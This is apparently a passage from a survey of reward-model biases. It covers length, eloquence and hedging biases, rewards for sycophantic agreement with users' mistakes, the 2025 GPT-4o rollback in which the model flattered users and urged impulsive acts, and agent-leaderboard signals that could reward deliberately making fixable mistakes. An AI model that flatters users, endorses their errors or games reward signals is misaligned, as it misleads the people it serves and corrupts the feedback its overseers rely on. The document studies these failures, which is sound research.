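In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of regression to the scores of a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the dialogues in HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 comparisons, for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets that the training was meant to instil. They called the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, spoilers. They then regressed the scores on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, which they call its imprint, is how much higher a text with the feature scores than one without it when the other labels are the same.

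They compared this reward model with an earlier version that OpenAssistant had trained only on other datasets. The earlier version scored harmless texts 0.85 lower than harmful ones. After training on HH-RLHF, the model scored them 2.09 higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the model learned what the dataset was meant to teach, but still gave eloquence a sizeable bonus.

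If eloquent answers tend to be better in some way that none of the 19 labels captures, the regression attributes the effect of that difference to eloquence. The bonus for eloquence therefore doesn't show that raters value eloquence, or even that the reward model rewards it. The audit shares this omitted-feature problem with the reward models it examines.

The trained reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of all pairs, but not all of these need be errors. If raters split 74 to 26 on every pair, a reward model that had learned those odds exactly would still disagree with 26% of the votes. The votes may well have been the problem in many of the disputed pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed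 with them both times. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell the responses apart either. But the two language models may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove the raters wrong.

Revel and colleagues also rewrote a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original votes fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. This is better evidence that the reward model responds to tone itself, because the content stayed nearly the same. However, raters did not vote on the rewritten pairs, and their preferences might have changed too.

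### Audits that change one property at a time

*One Bias After Another* extends this approach to five reward models, using questions with known answers. To test for length bias, the researchers collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution was the original or the expanded version.

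None of the five models passed. The oldest, an OpenAssistant model of the same type as the one Revel and colleagues studied, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually preferred the correct one when it was long. It behaves much like the length-only model in the first section, as if correctness were an omitted feature, at least on these problems.

Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected. The bias in these models probably comes from the choice of comparisons, not from what raters like. Similarly, a different mix of pairs turned the length-only model's bonus for length into a penalty.

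All five models were also biased against expressions of doubt. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this opening, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. A user would be better off if a wrong answer came with a warning, so this preference is a mistake, even though the raters who supplied the training votes may have shared it.

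To remove each bias, the researchers averaged the reward model's internal activations separately over texts with and without the relevant property, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then subtracted each text's component along that direction before computing its score. This reduced the biases involving length, doubt and the order of answers without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard benchmark. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models.

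After the correction for doubt, the reward models scored unhedged answers higher on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had not. So the models already contained some information about their own reliability, but their scores had barely reflected it. Model size was apparently not the limit for this feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows how to build a similar test for vagueness. A language model rewrites an answer to touch on many aspects without detail, then rewrites that vague version to go deeper into one aspect. Both rewrites come from the same model and are roughly the same length. But the vague version also covers more ground, which some readers may reasonably want.

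Simple formatting is easier to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures the share of an answer's words that repeat the question. A correlation between any of these measures and the score still has the same two explanations.

The test set in *BiasReducer* (2026) contains Arena pairs in which people voted against an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that prefers the longer answer in such a pair contradicts the human vote, so the test seems to separate the model's errors from the voters' bias.

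This separation is imperfect because the test selects pairs by the outcome of the vote. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of votes on every pair with a large difference in length. A reward model that predicts this rate exactly always scores the longer answer higher, so it gets every selected pair wrong. A fairer test would use all pairs with a large difference in length and compare the reward model's average predicted probability that the longer answer wins with the share of votes it actually wins. The zero-slope condition from the section on omitted features implies that the best fit of a model that can use length matches the voters' average tendency to choose longer answers, with larger differences in length weighted more heavily. If a reward model favors longer answers more than voters do on pairs like those in its training data, the excess comes from the model or its training.

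Some of the preference for length is also justified. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two ways to make a reward model less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Answers can also grow longer when training doesn't use human votes. In other work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, policies were trained with written checklists that put 90% of the weight on items an answer should contain. Longer answers satisfied more of these items, so the policies learned to write more.

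### Scores for agreeing with a mistaken user

According to the covariance theorems in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, weak optimization will make agreement with users' errors more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how often public reward models meet this condition.

One test of three public reward models used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

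The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant with "Are you sure?" On the remaining prompts, the corrections scored higher, so accuracy has some effect on these models' scores.

Shapira and colleagues then tested the prediction with best-of-N, using candidates from a different language model that was not told to agree or disagree. As $N$ grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because best-of-N selects whatever the reward model scores highly. But it also shows that scores on artificial responses can predict the direction of change among a policy's ordinary responses.

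Over the full set of prompts, a public version of this second language model that had gone through PPO agreed with users' errors more often than the second model did. This is weaker evidence because the experiment doesn't link that PPO training to the three reward models measured.

The 30% to 40% figure may reflect differences in style as well as in agreement, because the responses came from different instructions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might score an encouraging tone higher, and they didn't control for tone or length. A few prompts also contain no factual error, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

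Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling. Their experiment can't establish this, because it includes no human votes. A reward model that lacks the knowledge to judge whether muscle turns into fat may reward agreement instead, which would be a case of an omitted feature. If missing knowledge were the main cause, the largest of the three models should have favoured agreement less often. It didn't, but the models also differ in architecture and training, and even the largest is small by current standards.

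A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, provides better evidence about the raters because it analyzes votes directly. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. That analysis is also observational.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions than when strangers rate them. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it, and the user is the person most likely to share it. They suggest testing this by having both groups rate the same pairs of answers, which requires no reward model. People rate answers to their own questions in many Arena votes and when they give ratings inside a chatbot.

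### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

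OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

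We would expect this when rewards add up. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, but suppose agreeing responses score 0.3 lower on average than correcting ones under the old reward, and each of two changes adds 0.2 to agreeing responses. With either change alone, agreeing responses still score 0.1 lower, so weak optimization makes them rarer. With both, they score 0.1 higher and become more common. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

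OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. The win rate in the earlier section on moderate optimization could rise along with flattery for the same reason. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

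OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements look good
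- give more weight to testers' impressions
- let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Of the cases here, this one points most clearly to a bias that people really had. Users in the trial liked the new model, and OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the new reward. Such a run would show how much the thumbs data contributed.

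A thumbs-up also doesn't reflect how advice turns out, because people click soon after reading an answer, before they can know. Even a perfect model of these clicks would reward advice that feels good but turns out badly. Long-term satisfaction might capture some of how the advice turned out, but it takes longer to measure and depends on many things besides the answer.

### Scores based on behaviour

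A score based on what happens in a session avoids some of the bias in people's ratings, but it can also omit features. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections as well as votes. Within five months, it had to redefine two of the signals.

One signal was meant to measure how well an agent follows corrections, but it counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. The other signal measured how quickly agents recovered from failed commands, and it ignored sessions in which no command failed. The new versions count every turn that Arena can judge and every command, so avoiding mistakes now raises the score.

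Both problems came from the scores' definitions, which left out the mistakes that an agent avoided, and not from raters' tastes. Arena uses these scores to rank agents and doesn't say that anyone trained on them. Optimizing an agent for the first score would have rewarded it for making small, easily fixed mistakes.
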